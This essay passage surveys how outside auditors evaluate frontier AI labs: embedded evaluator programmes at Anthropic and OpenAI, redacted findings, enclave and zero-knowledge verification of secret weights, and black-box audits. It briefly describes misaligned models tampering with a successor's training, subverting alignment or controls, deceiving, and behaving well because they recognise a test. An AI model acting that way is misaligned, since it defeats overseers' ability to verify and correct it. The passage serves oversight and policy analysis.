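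Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late. A misaligned model could cause harm while the company is using it internally, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Evaluators also need to know whether the company's monitors cover all its uses of a model and how staff respond to warnings, neither of which they could learn from white-box access to the finished weights.

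Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

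OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope, so OpenAI can refuse access to a subject by keeping it out of the scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The table compares METR's first assessment at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI pilots. The METR staffing figures come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the others from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

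| Evaluator | Time | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Eleven weeks, equal to about 2.5 full-time staff | How much AI is speeding up the company's research |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six staff | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and the exploitation of flawed grading |

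Transluce's assignment addresses whether the company's alignment tests measure what they are supposed to, which more access to a model does not settle by itself. Apollo's assignment is the closest to a direct investigation of alignment. It covers training and internal use as well as tests, and Apollo may publicly explain the limits placed on its work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot programme as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

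In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Anthropic's description of the pledge could cover anything from a black-box test to on-site work like METR's at Anthropic's offices. The terms of each audit will therefore determine what the auditors can see and publish, and what the companies can refuse them. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

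### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's first assessment shows what auditors can learn from private documents. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report said the true factor was plausibly above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

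In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but, unlike Anthropic, thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public has to take much of an auditor's assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. But a second opinion on the redacted evidence would be useful, because METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

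The British House of Commons committee on business and science asked for the full report. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused because the information could help other AI developers, but acknowledged that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy does not rule out confidential disclosure to Parliament, and requested a confidential copy by 11 December.

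Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot repeat the check under comparable conditions. By that definition, METR's conclusions are fragile even though METR had unusually deep access, because a second evaluator could repeat the work only if Anthropic granted it the same access.

### Testing weights that stay secret

Auditors can carry out some checks without being trusted with the weights. For example, they can guard against a company giving them one model and customers another, or reporting a test score it never obtained.

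One method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose memory even the computer's owner cannot normally read. A test could run as follows:

1. The auditor writes a test program, and the developer checks that it will not send the weights anywhere.
2. The enclave loads the program. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
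3. Both sides check the signature. The developer then sends the weights in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test and returns the score with a fingerprint of the weights, and the chip signs both.
5. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the model in use. For this comparison, the developer must also serve customers from an enclave or prove in some other way which weights it uses.

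The result is only as reliable as the chip. In the TEE.fail attack (2025), researchers with physical access to the machine used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from widely used enclaves. A developer that runs the test in its own data centre also has physical access.

Seth and Sankarapu propose using enclaves to check evidence drawn from a model's internals. The developer would supply a probe, an experiment showing which components cause a behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all three within a fixed budget, such as one day on an H100 graphics processor, and publish the outcome even if it did not support the developer's evidence. They consider this feasible for some tests on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the full set on the largest models.

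Their pilot would not close the gap they describe, because it accepts only claims that a test set can decide and excludes a bare claim that a model has no hidden objective. One claim it accepts is "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons", but ordinary tests can already estimate how often the model fails to refuse. The proposed minimum AUROC of 0.95 for the probe is also a weak safeguard, since a probe that exceeds it can still miss most cases at a strict threshold.

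A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that a computation was correct without trusting the chip that ran it or seeing its secret inputs. Checking the proof can take far less work than repeating the computation, and random tests make that saving possible. Most of a network's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that A times B equals C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes three million. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ.

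Here the checker would need to know A and B. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The checker can then use cryptographic methods to run random tests on the committed weights.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve that does this for language models. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its performance on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check. Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much computation per graphics processor as running the model normally,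 and up to 94 times under heavy load.

Large tests would therefore be slow. At FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens a second, proving a million answers of this length would take one graphics processor about 108 days. A test of that size, if it found no failures, would support a limit of three failures per million.

Spot checks on a model in use would be cheaper. If a company had to prove one randomly chosen answer in 1,000, its computing costs would rise by about 7%. If it secretly used another model for 1% of requests, 300 such checks would have a 95% chance of detecting the switch. The checks work only if the company cannot predict which answers it will have to prove, and if the prover can reproduce the original answers exactly.

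FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that its protocol is sound, and wrote a slow checker in Lean as a reference for the fast one. The two checkers gave the same result on every test proof. But Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so people still have to compare them.

Both methods can establish which weights ran and what a test returned, but not that the test measures alignment. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, the proof of its score is just as valid as an aligned model's. Further training changes the weights, so they no longer match the commitment. An auditor can then tell that the old result no longer applies, but not whether the new model is worse.

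The developer could, in principle, run a formal verifier on the secret weights instead of a benchmark, and so prove a property of the network without showing anyone else the weights. For large language models, the obstacle would be the verifier's limits rather than the secrecy of the weights.

### The case for black-box audits

Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input-output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They are right about it as a general claim, though black-box audits do have practical advantages.

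Black-box tests are quick enough to repeat. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks to answer one question about one company, while a tester can run the same set of prompts on every major model in a few days. Using the same prompts also makes the results comparable, whereas embedded evaluators' findings are hard to compare because they work with different tools and limits at each company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise important alongside access.

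Black-box audits also put fewer secrets at risk, since the tester never handles weights or internal documents. They can be more independent too, because anyone who buys ordinary access to a released model can test it and publish the results without letting the developer redact them first, although the developer can close the tester's account. Embedded evaluators depend on the developer for workspace, equipment and permission to return.

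These advantages matter most when black-box testing suits the claim being checked, such as a claim about bias or the presence of a dangerous ability. A black-box audit that finds no problems is harmful if people take it as proof that a model has no hidden objective, because it may discourage the deeper scrutiny that Casper and colleagues recommend.

Even a test that is easy to run and repeat can lose its value once the developer has seen it. Testers who query a model on the developer's servers reveal their questions to the developer, who could train the next model on them. A secure enclave would keep the questions secret, but the testers would again need the developer's cooperation.
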